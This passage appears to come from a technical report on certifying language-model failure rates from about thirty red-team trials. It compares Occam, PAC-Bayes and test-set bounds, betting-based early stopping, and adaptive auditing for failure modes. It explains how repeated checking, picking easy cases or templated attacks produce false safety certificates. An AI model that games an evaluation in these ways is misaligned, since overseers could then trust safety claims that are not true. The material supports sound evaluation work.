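Splitting the cases becomes worthwhile when the list of configurations is long enough. Suppose there are N cases in all. One team uses all of them to choose and certify a configuration, and the winner had prior weight π. Its Occam bound after no failures is 1 − (πδ)^(1/N). Another team holds out n cases and chooses on the rest, which gives 1 − δ^(1/n) if the held-out cases are clean. The Occam bound is lower when (πδ)^(1/N) is greater than δ^(1/n). Raising both sides to the power N and dividing by δ gives

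> π > δ^(N/n − 1).

| Held out, of thirty | Limit if clean | Prior weight at which using all thirty breaks even | Longest evenly weighted list that beats holding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 0.25% | 399 |
| 15 | 18.1% | 5% | 19 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 22% | 4 |
| 25 | 11.3% | 55% | 1 |

With eight configurations and an even prior, using all thirty cases gives a tighter bound than holding out 17 or fewer, but a looser one than holding out 18 or more. If the chosen configuration had half the prior weight, the threshold would rise from 18 to 25. Holding out 25 leaves only five cases for choosing, too few to reliably tell a configuration that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 15% of the time. The rule compares only the bounds, but a team that holds out most of its cases may pick a worse configuration and so get a low bound less often.

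The PAC-Bayes-kl bound requires a weight 2√N times as large, or about 11 times with thirty cases. To match a split into two halves, the winner must then have 55% of the prior weight, which is why the 18.4% in the table of eight configurations is slightly worse than the 18.1%.

### When the winner fails some trials

When there are failures, the limit from a split also depends on which half they land in. Suppose the best of the eight configurations fails one of the thirty cases, and the team would choose it either way. With an even prior, the Occam bound is 21.6%. If the team splits the cases in half, the limit is 18.1% when the failure lands among the fifteen used for choosing and 27.9% when it lands among the fifteen used for testing. The two are equally likely, so the limit averages 23.0%. The break-even prior weight is 38% if the failure lands in the choosing half and 1.4% if it lands in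 the testing half, but the team has to decide whether to split before it knows which will happen.

If the winning configuration fails two cases, one in each half, the break-even prior weight rises from 5% with no failures to 8.4%. Failures that divide evenly therefore make holding out somewhat more attractive. With eight configurations, holding out still gives the worse bound, because an even prior gives each configuration a weight of 12.5%, which is above the break-even weight.

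A team that uses development data to choose one candidate faces a different problem, because its choice may fail test cases while another candidate passes them all. If the chosen candidate fails one case, the upper limit on its failure rate is 14.9%, still below the 15.6% the team would have got by testing all eight candidates and choosing one with no failures. If it fails two, the limit is 19.5%, and testing all eight would have given a lower limit if another candidate had passed every case.

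The team can't switch methods at that point, but it can plan for the possibility. Suppose it gives the development favourite 90% of the prior weight and divides the rest among the other seven. If the favourite passes all thirty trials, the Occam bound is 9.8%, only 0.3 percentage points above the bound for a fixed choice. If the favourite does badly and a rival passes all thirty, the team can ship the rival with a bound of 21.5%. The main drawback is the extra runs, since the team has to test any rival it might want to ship.

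### How much the prior must already know

The break-even rule applies when a developer ships a single configuration. In *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) ask how much prior weight any posterior needs, including one spread over many configurations. They prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the lowest bound any posterior can reach depends only on how the prior spreads its weight over the observed failure rates.

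Catoni's bound shows why. Let k(h) be the number of trials that configuration h failed. With the best posterior for a given β, the bound becomes

> p(Q) ≤ [1 − (δZ)^(1/n)] / (1 − e^(−β)), where Z = Σ P(h) e^(−βk(h)).

Only Z depends on the configurations, and it is large only if the prior puts a lot of weight on those with few failures. With thirty trials and β = 2, a limit of 15% requires at least 20% of the prior weight to be on configurations with no failures, and a limit of 12% requires at least 71%.

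For large neural networks, the prior needs to put only a tiny probability on accurate networks, but even that is hard to achieve. Picard-Weibel and colleagues use a looser version of Catoni's bound to seek an error limit of 1.5% at 96.5% confidence on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. To get this limit, the prior must put a probability of more than about 5 × 10⁻¹² on networks that get fewer than 1.65% of the images wrong. Random guessing gets fewer than 1.65% wrong with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even a prior that sorts the images perfectly into twenty groups, and only guesses which digit each group shows, reaches only 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰.

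In practice, researchers train the prior on part of the data so that it puts enough weight on good networks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues object that this training has already found the good networks before PAC-Bayes is applied. The prior must also be narrow to give a tight bound, which keeps the posterior close to it, so the method becomes "an unduly complex way to get test bounds". They also complain that such bounds don't explain why neural networks generalise, which need not concern a developer who only wants a certificate. Their recomputation of published results is more relevant to that developer, because a plain test of the prior's central network usually gave a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes.

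They give an example in which the posterior helps. Suppose there are two predictors and 500 cases. One predictor makes no errors, the other is wrong half the time, and the prior gives them equal weight. A random draw from the prior is wrong on 25% of the cases, so no test of that draw could give a limit below 25%. The best posterior moves almost all its weight to the perfect predictor, and their version of Catoni's bound gives 6.2%. A prior fixed on a single predictor with a 10% error rate has a lower average error rate than the mixture, but its bound is higher, at 15.5%. The bound depends on how much weight the prior puts on good predictors, so the prior's average error rate can be misleading.

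The same thing happens with thirty cases. If one of two equally weighted configurations passes every trial and the other fails fifteen, the Occam bound for the first is 11.6%, while a configuration fixed in advance that fails three has a limit of 23.9%. But a developer would rarely start certification without knowing which of two such configurations was better. One that fails half the time has only a 3% chance of passing five development cases in a row, so the developer could almost always drop it after those five, test the other on all thirty, and publish a bound of 9.5% if it passed them all.

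## Experiments that compare the two kinds of bound

The formulas show which bound is lower for a given test record, but not how much a model improves by learning from every case. Foong and colleagues measured both in an experiment with datasets of thirty and sixty cases and an error probability of 10%.

### One-dimensional tasks

Each task was to sort numbers between −2 and 2 into two classes. To create a task, the experimenters drew a smooth random curve from a Gaussian process and labelled each number by whether the curve was above or below zero at that point. They kept only tasks in which the two labels were about equally common, so always guessing the same label would be wrong about half the time. For each task they also drew 300 extra points and hid them from the learners. They used these points to estimate every classifier's true error rate, an estimate that a developer with thirty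 cases does not have.

Foong and colleagues wanted to find out how low each bound could go in principle. A standard learning algorithm might have suited one bound better than another, so they trained neural networks that take a small dataset as input and produce a classifier. They trained one network for each PAC-Bayes bound on 80,000 tasks, to make that bound as low as possible on average. The binomial tail and Chernoff bounds shared a network trained to produce classifiers with few test errors, because both bounds fall when test errors do. The researchers then computed the bounds on 1,024 new tasks. These bounds remain valid because the training used no data from the new tasks.

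For the test-set bounds, the network built a classifier from one part of the dataset and was tested on the rest. For the PAC-Bayes bounds, it built a prior from one part and a posterior from the whole dataset, and the bound was computed from errors on the data not used for the prior. The prior and posterior were Gaussian distributions over the classifier's weights. The share of the data used for training or for the prior ranged from zero to 80%. Foong and colleagues did not correct any of the bounds for trying several shares, since they only wanted to compare the bounds with one another.

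### Which bound was lowest

The binomial tail bound gave the lowest average limit, with 40% of the data used for training and 60% for testing. The next lowest were two PAC-Bayes bounds, Catoni's and one with a learned comparator. With 40% of the data used to learn the prior, both were slightly lower than the Chernoff test-set bound at any split. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound was the loosest.

All the bounds were well above the true error rates. For thirty cases, Foong and colleagues plot the average bounds on a scale from 20% to 40% and the average true error on a scale from 4% to 8%. For sixty cases, the scales run from 10% to 25% for the bounds and from 2% to 5% for the true error.

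Catoni's bound, the bound with the learned comparator and the "conjectured" bound gave almost identical results. The conjectured bound is unproven, but no comparator can beat it on average, so a better comparator would have improved the results very little here.

The experiments also used 80,000 training tasks, which a developer would lack, to tune both the PAC-Bayes prior and the parameter β in Catoni's bound. Foong and colleagues attribute the poor result of PAC-Bayes-kl to its lack of a tunable parameter, and add that this lack can be an advantage when there are no similar tasks to tune on. A developer with a single set of thirty cases has to guess β.

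The type of network made little difference to the results. A second type gave very similar test-set bounds with thirty cases and slightly worse ones with sixty. Its version of Catoni's bound was as tight as the first type's or slightly looser, except in two settings where the training seems to have gone wrong.

The binomial tail bound requires a whole number of errors, but a classifier drawn at random from a posterior has only a probability of error on each case. Training had made the test-set network's classifiers almost deterministic, so the experimenters made them fully deterministic before counting errors. They note that the bound also applies to a random classifier if the tester draws one random outcome for each test case. This method works for language models whose replies vary, because one sampled reply per case gives one pass-or-fail trial.

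### A better certificate for a worse classifier

Foong and colleagues show that, on one dataset of thirty cases and with a 40% share, the classifier with the lowest certificate had about twice the true error rate of the PAC-Bayes classifier.

| | Held-out test | PAC-Bayes, learned comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that shaped the classifier | 12 | 30 |
| Cases on which the bound counts errors | 18 | 18 |
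| Upper limit at 90% confidence | 20% (binomial tail), 24% (Chernoff) | 22% |
| True error rate | 8.7% | 4.5% |

The held-out classifier made one error on its 18 test cases. The PAC-Bayes posterior had a KL divergence of 1.43 from its prior. For its limit to be 22%, the posterior's average error on the 18 risk-set cases must have been about 1% or less. A classifier fixed in advance with a 1% average error would have had a Chernoff bound of about 15%, so learning from the risk set added about seven percentage points to the limit.

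The true error differs because the amount of training data differs. In these tasks a classifier makes its mistakes near the points where the label changes, and the uncertain region around each point shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training cases. Training on thirty cases instead of twelve should therefore reduce the error by a factor of about 2.5, which is close to the observed factor of two.

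Users are affected by the true error rate, which in the example is 8.7% for the held-out classifier and 4.5% for the PAC-Bayes classifier. A developer who knew both rates would deploy the PAC-Bayes classifier, even though its certificate is two points higher. But a developer can't learn those rates from thirty cases. Even an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 430 trials of each classifier.

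The developer can often find out beforehand how much its system gains from extra cases. If the failure rate on development data is still falling as the developer adds cases, holding out 60% of them will produce a noticeably worse system. If the failure rate has levelled off, holding them out will make the system almost no worse, and the binomial tail bound is the better choice.

Certified bounds are a poor way to rank models. A bound can be low because the model rarely fails, because the bound uses many trials, or because the formula is tight, and only the first of these is a property of the model. A regulator who required a proven error rate below 21% would approve the held-out classifier in the example and reject the better one. Such a rule would give developers a reason to withhold useful data from their models. It makes more sense to choose the model on the best available evidence of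 quality and then look for the lowest valid bound on its error rate.

A developer might also certify the held-out classifier and then retrain it on all thirty cases before release. The retrained version would probably be better, but the certificate would not cover it because nobody would have tested it. The developer could publish the 20% limit for the earlier version and argue that extra training data rarely makes a classifier worse, which may well be true but is an additional assumption.

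### Fourteen published results recomputed

Picard-Weibel and colleagues made a similar comparison on much larger datasets. They took fourteen PAC-Bayes results from two 2021 papers by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. Those papers trained a network on part of the data, centred the prior on that network and computed a bound from the remaining cases. Picard-Weibel and colleagues instead used the remaining cases as a test set for the network at the centre of the prior. The test-set bound was lower in thirteen of the fourteen comparisons, at the same 96.5% confidence. The table gives eight of the comparisons.

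| Dataset | Cases in the bound | PAC-Bayes bound | Test-set bound | Test error of the prior's central network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioresponse | 1,500 | 31.8% | 29.1% | 26.1% |
| Spambase | 1,840 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Mammography | 4,473 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 30,000 | 1.55% | 1.20% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR, 9 layers, 50% of data for prior | 30,000 | 29.0% | 25.8% | 25.2% |
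| CIFAR, 9 layers, 70% of data for prior | 18,000 | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR, 15 layers, 70% of data for prior | 18,000 | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.9% |

The test-set bounds in the table are Chernoff bounds, and Picard-Weibel and colleagues note that binomial ones would be slightly tighter. On Electricity, the only dataset where PAC-Bayes gave the lower bound, the binomial tail bound would be about 22.7%, still above the PAC-Bayes bound of 22.3%. If the 22.3% came from the PAC-Bayes-kl formula, the posterior's error on the 18,124 cases must have been about 21% or less, compared with 22.1% for the prior's central network. In that case, the posterior had learned enough from the extra data to outweigh the penalty for moving away from the prior.

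The CIFAR rows, on classifying small photographs, show how much a better prior can help. Raising the prior's share of the data from 50% to 70% cut the PAC-Bayes bound for the nine-layer network by more than five points, although the risk set shrank from 30,000 to 18,000 cases. The same change lowered the bounds for the 13-layer and 15-layer networks. The test-set bounds fell too, because the network at the centre of the prior had improved.

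These evaluation sets held between 1,500 and 30,000 cases, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gap would be with thirty. The part of the gap due to the log(2√n) term in the PAC-Bayes-kl bound would certainly be larger, because that term adds 0.0002 to the right-hand side with 30,000 cases and 0.08 with thirty. On the other hand, holding out half the data harms a model much more with thirty cases than with a large dataset. The recomputation also lists no true error rates for the posteriors, so it does not show whether the lower certificate again went to the worse model.

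### Earlier comparisons

In earlier experiments, test-set bounds had usually been tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds. Foong and colleagues recount that Langford's 2005 tutorial found this on datasets of about 145 cases. Interest in PAC-Bayes revived in 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy obtained an error bound below 100% for a neural network with far more parameters than training cases.

In 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reported much tighter bounds with priors built from data. Dziugaite and colleagues, who also favoured such priors, said the same year that a test set would give even tighter bounds. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than those from a conventional split into training and test data.

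### Bounds for a language model's prompt

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the two kinds of bound on a language model, or on a few dozen cases of any kind. Guan and colleagues' 2025 experiment used at least 100 cases and had no held-out test set. The closest work on language models is *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025), which computes PAC-Bayes bounds for prompts that tell Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech.

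Their prior gives every possible prompt the probability that a language model would generate it after a short introduction, such as a statement that the task is to classify hate speech. If the developer ships a single prompt, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is smaller for short, natural prompts than for long, unusual ones. An automated search edited prompts for 200 steps to find one with a low bound at 90% confidence. The table shows four of the prompts, with the bounds calculated as if each prompt had run on 160 cases.

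| Prompt | KL divergence | Error on search cases | Test error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 26.9 | 17.5% | 14.5% | 64.4% |
| Optimised for accuracy | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95.3% |
| Optimised for the bound | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| Optimised for the bound, with an optimised prior | 28.9 | 13.3% | 10.4% | 58.7% |

Optimising for accuracy produced a long definition of hate speech that did well on the search cases but worse on the test cases. Optimising for the bound produced "Is this hate speech?", which made more errors on the search cases but fewer on the test cases. The KL penalty discouraged overfitting. In this experiment, the prompt with the lowest certificate was better than the one optimised for accuracy, although the prompt with the lowest test error had the second-lowest certificate. The optimised prior came from prompts that an earlier search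 had found, so its bound is valid only if that search used different cases.

The published bounds match the paper's formula only if the formula's last term is halved. As printed, the formula gives 61% for the best prompt instead of 46.8%. The 46.8% bound is still valid because the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is tighter, at about 37% for the same error rate and KL divergence.

Madras and colleagues report test errors alongside these limits, but no test-set bounds. If a prompt fixed in advance had failed 21 of 160 cases, the same error rate as the best prompt, its binomial tail bound would be about 17% at 90% confidence. If the search had used only half the cases and the prompt it chose had failed 11 of the other 80, the bound would be about 20%, also far below 37%.

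Most of the difference comes from the size of the prior's search space. A KL divergence of 17.4 is what a developer would get by choosing one prompt from an evenly weighted list of about 37 million. If the same prompt had come from a list of twenty, the Occam bound would be about 21%. With only thirty cases, a divergence of 17.4 makes the bound nearly useless, because the PAC-Bayes-kl limit would be 52% at 90% confidence even if the prompt made no errors.

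### From toy classifiers to language-model configurations

Foong and colleagues warn that their results may not be representative of more realistic datasets, and that they used Gaussian priors and posteriors for convenience. The binomial tail bound still has the advantage for language models when the configuration is fixed before testing, because that advantage follows from the mathematics.

The twofold difference in true error is much less likely to carry over to a language model. The toy classifiers had to learn each new task from 12 or 30 labelled points. A language model is already trained, and a team usually has far more development data than red-team cases, so thirty extra cases add little unless they expose a kind of failure the development data missed.

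Suppose the thirty cases only help the developer choose between two configurations, which fail independently 5% and 15% of the time. If the developer picks the one with fewer failures and breaks ties at random, it chooses the better configuration 79% of the time with twelve cases and 90% with thirty. The average failure rate of the configuration it ships is 7.1% with twelve cases and 6.0% with thirty. This gain is real but much smaller than the halving in the toy experiment.

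With a list this short, the developer may get both a better choice of configuration and a lower limit by using all thirty cases with the Occam bound. If the chosen configuration has no failures, the 95% limit on its failure rate is 11.6%. Choosing on twelve cases and testing on the other eighteen gives a limit of at least 15.3%. Using all thirty cases takes 60 runs instead of 42. Foong and colleagues could not use the Occam bound directly, because their classifiers had continuous weights.

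Gaussian priors also poorly represent what a developer knows about a list of system prompts or filter settings. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it cannot put high weight on two very different classifiers without also giving weight to everything between them. A prior over a list can put 45% on each of two unrelated candidates and divide the remaining 10% among the others. However, a developer has much less information for setting those weights than 80,000 similar tasks provide.

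A team that has already scored several configurations on a few thousand cheap prompts can run a more relevant experiment on its own records. It draws thirty prompts at random, applies each method to them, and records the method's limit and the configuration it selects. It then looks up how often that configuration failed on the remaining prompts, and repeats this a thousand times. The experiment needs no new model runs, and it measures both the average limit and the average failure rate of the configurations the team would ship. The results will be a good guide to the red-team cases only if the configurations differ on those cases about as much as they do on the cheap prompts.

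## Red-teaming that adapts or stops early

The bounds described so far hold if the developer fixes the number of trials beforehand and draws the cases at random. Red teams often stop when the results look good, or choose each attack based on the last one. Early stopping is easy to correct for statistically, but adaptive choice of cases is harder to handle because it changes what the trials measure.

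### How repeated checking inflates the error

Suppose a developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its model fails at most 15% of the time. A fixed test of 19 trials with no failures would support this claim, as would a fixed test of 30 trials with at most one failure. The developer runs 19 trials and stops if there are no failures. If there is one, it runs 11 more trials and hopes for no further failures.

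A model that fails 15% of the time has a 4.6% chance of passing all of the first 19 trials, and a 2.6% chance of failing exactly one of them and then passing the next 11. The developer therefore issues a false certificate about 7.1% of the time, although either test alone would do so less than 5% of the time. The error rate keeps growing if the developer extends the test further.

| Trials so far | Failures allowed | Error of this test alone | Chance of a false certificate by this point |
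|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 30 | 1 | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| 40 | 2 | 4.9% | 8.9% |
| 50 | 3 | 4.6% | 10.1% |

Someone who continually checks a standard test, with no limit on the number of trials, is certain to get a false certificate eventually, as Zhou and colleagues note.

Stopping early because the model has failed too often does no harm, since the developer then issues no certificate. Checking the results once before the end also does little harm if the check is planned. For example, the developer could plan to stop after 26 trials if all are clean, and otherwise to run all thirty and allow at most one failure. A model with a 15% failure rate would then pass 4.96% of the time, which is within the 5% allowed. But many red teams can't say in advance when they will want to stop.

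### Betting against a high failure rate

An e-process lets the developer check after every trial without a schedule. Suppose a sceptic maintains that the failure rate is at least p₀. The developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against this on each trial, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly p₀. To do so it picks a lower rate, r, and multiplies its capital by

> (1 − r)/(1 − p₀) after a pass, and r/p₀ after a failure.

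If the true rate is p₀, the average multiplier is (1 − r) + r = 1, so the game is fair. If the true rate is higher, the average multiplier is below 1. The developer can expect to make money only if the sceptic is wrong, so a large capital is evidence that the failure rate is below p₀. *CELEUS* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, defines an e-process more generally as a process that starts at 1, never goes negative, and has an average value of at most 1 under the hypothesis when the developer stops, whatever rule the developer uses to decide when to stop.

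Ville's inequality gives the amount of capital needed. If the sceptic is right, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. *SCARCE* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking δ = 1/20, suppose the developer stops when its capital reaches 20 or after some maximum number of trials, whichever comes first. No choice of when to quit can make a fair game favourable (*E-values as statistical evidence*, 2026), so if the sceptic is right, the average capital on stopping is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it has reached 20 is at most one in twenty. The argument works for any maximum, so it also covers a test with no maximum. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the result as Markov's inequality extended to all times at once.

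A developer whose capital reaches 20 can therefore stop and state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p₀.

### The bet for a 10% claim

When p₀ = 10% and the developer bets on a failure rate of zero, each clean trial multiplies its capital by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The capital reaches 20 after 29 clean trials, the same number the fixed test needs. A single failure reduces the capital to zero and ends the test.

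If it bets on a 2% failure rate, each clean trial multiplies the capital by 0.98/0.9, or 1.089, and it needs 36 clean trials. Each failure multiplies the capital by 0.2, and recovering that loss takes about 19 more clean trials.

| Rate bet on | A failure multiplies capital by | Trials needed, no failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 29 | never | never |
| 1% | 0.1 | 32 | 57 | 82 |
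| 2% | 0.2 | 36 | 56 | 75 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 56 | 70 | 84 |
| Fixed test | – | 29 | 46 | 61 |

The developer can also split its money between two values of r. With half on 0% and half on 2%, the money reaches 20 after 31 clean trials, and if one trial fails, it can still reach 20 after 64 trials. The developer may also change r during the test, provided it sets each bet before seeing the next result.

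Stopping early saves few trials here. If the true failure rate is 1%, a fixed test of 46 trials with one failure allowed passes the model 92% of the time. The 2% bet, with a maximum of 56 trials, passes it 90% of the time and takes about 42 trials on average. The bet's main advantage is that the developer can stop at any time, or add trials when more money arrives, without planning this in advance.

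The saving is larger when the truth is far from the hypothesis. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses an e-process to check whether an online service has secretly replaced the model it advertises. The test stopped after about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a different-sized model from the same family, but it almost never stopped within 200 queries when the only change was a randomness setting.

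At p₀ = 10%, thirty clean trials bring the capital of the 2% bet to only 12.9, short of the required 20. The upper limit on the failure rate is the largest p₀ at which the capital is still below 20. This limit is 11.3% after thirty clean trials and 18.1% after thirty trials with one failure, compared with 9.5% and 14.9% for the fixed test. A developer who will never run more than thirty trials can use a lower threshold, because *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that 1/δ is stricter than necessary when the number of trials is capped. With a cap of thirty, a threshold of 11.8 is enough for the 2% bet at p₀ = 10%, and 29 clean trials reach it.

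Simpler formulas for continual checking give loose bounds with only about thirty trials. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) adds to the observed failure rate a margin that depends only on the number of trials and the confidence level. At thirty trials the margin is 30 percentage points, and certifying a failure rate of at most 10% would take 296 trials with no failures.

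### Choosing the next case from the last result

Suppose a generator produces ten equally common kinds of attack, and a model always fails on one kind and never on the other nine. Its failure rate is 10%. A red team that finds the weak kind on its fifth trial and stays with it will record 26 failures in thirty trials, while a team that concentrates on the wrong kinds may record none. Neither count is a good estimate of the model's average failure rate.

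A clean record from skilled, determined attackers may be stronger evidence than a clean random sample, but the team with the wrong lead always misses the weak kind, which thirty random attacks would miss only 4.2% of the time. Zhou and colleagues state that arbitrary sampling cannot test a model's average performance. *CART* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that uses each result to choose the next test. The system found more failures than replaying a fixed set of attacks did, but according to the paper's conclusion, the results don't estimate failure rates in deployment.

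Betting doesn't solve this. When the sceptic is right, the game is fair or unfavourable only if each new case has at least a p₀ chance of failure, and a team that picks easy cases breaks that condition.

A developer can choose cases adaptively and still bound the average if a computer draws each case at random with known probabilities. The computer then multiplies each result by the case's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability of being drawn. The weighted result has the correct expected value no matter how the drawing probabilities depend on earlier results, as long as none of them is zero.

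The weights can increase the number of trials needed. Suppose 10% of a generator's attacks look dangerous and 90% look ordinary, and the developer runs half its trials on each group. A 10% claim then takes 53 clean trials instead of 29, because all the failures might be among the ordinary attacks. In that case the model would fail 11.1% of the ordinary attacks, but only 5.6% of the trials, since half the trials use ordinary attacks. If the developer runs 90% of its trials on the dangerous-looking group, it needs 269 clean trials.

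Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, find the same effect when they use earlier models' results to pick informative benchmark questions. Very small selection probabilities force cautious bets, so the capital grows slowly. On some of their synthetic datasets, uniform sampling beat the adaptive rules.

Adaptive selection works better when cases are plentiful and only grading takes much effort. *CELEUS* quickly guesses the score of every case in a large pool, then chooses cases to grade and uses the weighted results to correct its guesses. It reached its target precision with 54 to 62% fewer graded cases than the methods it was compared with. But it runs the model on the whole pool first, which is impractical for long agent runs. It also adds a margin for the difference between the pool and the wider population. With half of a 5% error probability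 assigned to it, that margin is 1.5 percentage points for a pool of 10,000 cases and 27 points for a pool of thirty.

### Auditing for a failure mode instead

Human red-teamers cannot state the probability with which they chose an attack, so Zhou and colleagues ask whether the model has a failure mode instead of asking about its average score. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a set share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the model's average score is below a threshold.

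The audit tests two opposing hypotheses. The "model's null" is that no failure mode exists. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy will find one within a budget of m trials and from then on select only failing subgroups. Rejecting the model's null shows that the system has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's null means that the system has passed this particular audit. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so each test can use the full 5% error probability.

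On each trial the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a case from it at random and bets that the model does badly there. If the threshold is 85% accuracy and the auditor bets on 50%, a wrong answer multiplies the auditor's capital by 0.5/0.15, or 3.3, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.5/0.85, or 0.59. Three wrong answers in a row are enough to reject the null hypothesis that the model meets the threshold on every large enough subgroup. The auditor may choose among these subgroups in any way, because no choice makes the bet favourable if the null hypothesis is true. But an auditor who writes cases by hand may have found a weakness that affects far fewer inputs than the 5% minimum, and the null hypothesis doesn't cover subgroups that small.

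Passing an audit takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a test is valid at every stopping time, its chance of rejecting the auditor's null before trial m is at most the allowed error rate, even when the null is false. An auditor could still find a failure at the end of the budget, so the bets on passing start only at trial m. The main experiments use m = 40, which is more than thirty cases. With m = 10 and an 85% threshold, even the largest bet needs 19 correct answers in a row, from trial 10 to trial 28.

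A pass shows only that at least one subgroup the auditor chose from trial m onwards met the threshold. The paper's duality theorem connects this to the whole system if the auditor's strategy is certain to settle eventually on failing subgroups whenever any exist. In that case, as the budget grows without limit, the auditor's null is false exactly when the model has no failure mode. The theorem does not establish how strong an auditor is after thirty trials.

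### When about twenty observations were enough

Zhou and colleagues ran one set of experiments on 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers. They made the simulated model weak in chemistry to varying degrees and kept it at or above the 85% threshold in biology and physics. They repeated each setting 100 times, with at most 250 observations per audit.

The fastest audits took 15 to 25 observations. In these audits, an "oracle" auditor knew from the start which subgroup was failing and concluded that a failure mode existed. No audit certified a model as safe with so few cases.

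A larger weakness also takes fewer observations to detect. In the worst setting, accuracy in chemistry was between 25% and 40%. With the best possible bet, an auditor who samples only a subgroup with 40% accuracy needs about six observations on average to reject an 85% threshold, compared with about ninety if the subgroup's accuracy is 75%.

Among auditors that had to find the weakness themselves, the most successful method learned which questions the model was likely to get wrong, adjusted the size of its bets, and allowed for a learning period before the failures appeared. Auditors that sampled evenly across known subgroups, or followed a plan learned beforehand, often passed models that had a failure mode. These passes were statistically correct because each weak auditor's null hypothesis was false, but a reader could easily take them as evidence of safety. When no failure mode existed,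 stronger auditors needed more observations before passing the model, because they kept choosing its weakest areas.

The paper also audits a real system that extracts information on housing, substance use and similar matters from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. With a threshold of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were. All these auditors were automated, so the experiments don't show how well human red-teamers would do.

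With thirty cases, adaptive red-teaming is therefore better for finding a serious weakness than for certifying a low failure rate. A developer who needs both can use the adaptive trials as development data and certify the final model on separate random cases.

### PAC-Bayes bounds at any stopping time

PAC-Bayes bounds can also allow for early stopping. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, point out that the usual versions are invalid if the number of trials depends on the results. They fix this by using Ville's inequality where the generic proof uses Markov's.

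Catoni's bound allows early stopping without becoming any looser. Its proof averages a product over the prior, with one factor per trial. A configuration with failure rate p contributes 1/(1 − p(1 − e^(−β))) for a pass and e^(−β) times that for a failure. Each factor averages 1, so the product is like a gambler's money after a series of fair bets. With β = 2 and p = 10%, the gambler is in effect betting on a failure rate of about 1.5%. Averaging over the prior is like dividing the starting money among the configurations by prior weight, and Ville's inequality then makes the bound hold for every number of trials at once.

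The PAC-Bayes-kl bound needs a different constant if testing can stop early. *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (Jang, Jun and colleagues, 2023) replaces 2√n with √π Γ(n + 1)/Γ(n + ½), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. At thirty trials this is 9.75, slightly less than the usual 10.95, which is a rounded-up value of the exact constant for a fixed thirty trials. Replacing that exact constant with 9.75 to allow early stopping raises the upper limit on the failure rate, after thirty trials with no failures, from 15.4% to 16.1%.

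*More PAC-Bayes bounds* gives a method that works for any bound. It divides δ among all possible numbers of trials, and the bound at n trials uses an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²). At thirty trials this adds 7.3 to the logarithmic term, more than twice what 95% confidence adds. The table compares the results for one configuration and thirty clean trials.

| Bound | Number of trials fixed | Valid at any stopping time |
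|---|---|---|
| Binomial tail, δ divided | 9.5% | 29.0% |
| Catoni, β = 2 | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| PAC-Bayes-kl, new constant | 16.4% | 16.1% |
| PAC-Bayes-kl, δ divided | 16.4% | 34.5% |

A team can use the same results to choose a prompt and to decide when to stop testing. Suppose it tests twenty filter prompts on the same cases, checks the results after every trial, and stops at thirty with a prompt that has no failures. Catoni's bound with β = 2 and an even prior gives an upper bound of 20.9% on that prompt's failure rate. The Occam bound gives 18.1%, but only if the number of trials is fixed at thirty in advance.

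Many of the bounds that Chugg and colleagues derive do not require independent cases, so they can be used when a red team adapts its attacks. They then limit only the model's average chance of failure on the cases the team chose. If none of an adaptive team's thirty attacks succeeds, Catoni's bound implies with 95% confidence that those attacks had at most an 11.0% chance of success on average, but it gives no limit for attacks the team did not try.

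## From a bound per trial to a claim about deployment

A valid certificate puts an upper bound on the probability that one new case from the team's generator ends in a failure that the team's grader recognises. The public cares about other things, such as whether anyone will get the model to do serious harm during a year of use. Each step from the certificate to a claim like that either raises the bound or needs an assumption that the team cannot check using the trials. Almost all of these problems affect test-set and PAC-Bayes bounds equally, because both use the same scored cases and their proofs require those cases to be independent draws.

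### Cases that share a source

Suppose a red team writes six attack templates and fills in each one five ways to get thirty prompts. If the model either resists all five versions of a template or fails on all five, the team has only six trials. If there are no failures, the bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%, instead of 9.5%. The 39% bound holds however similar the versions are, provided the templates are drawn independently, because picking one prompt at random from each template would give six independent trials.

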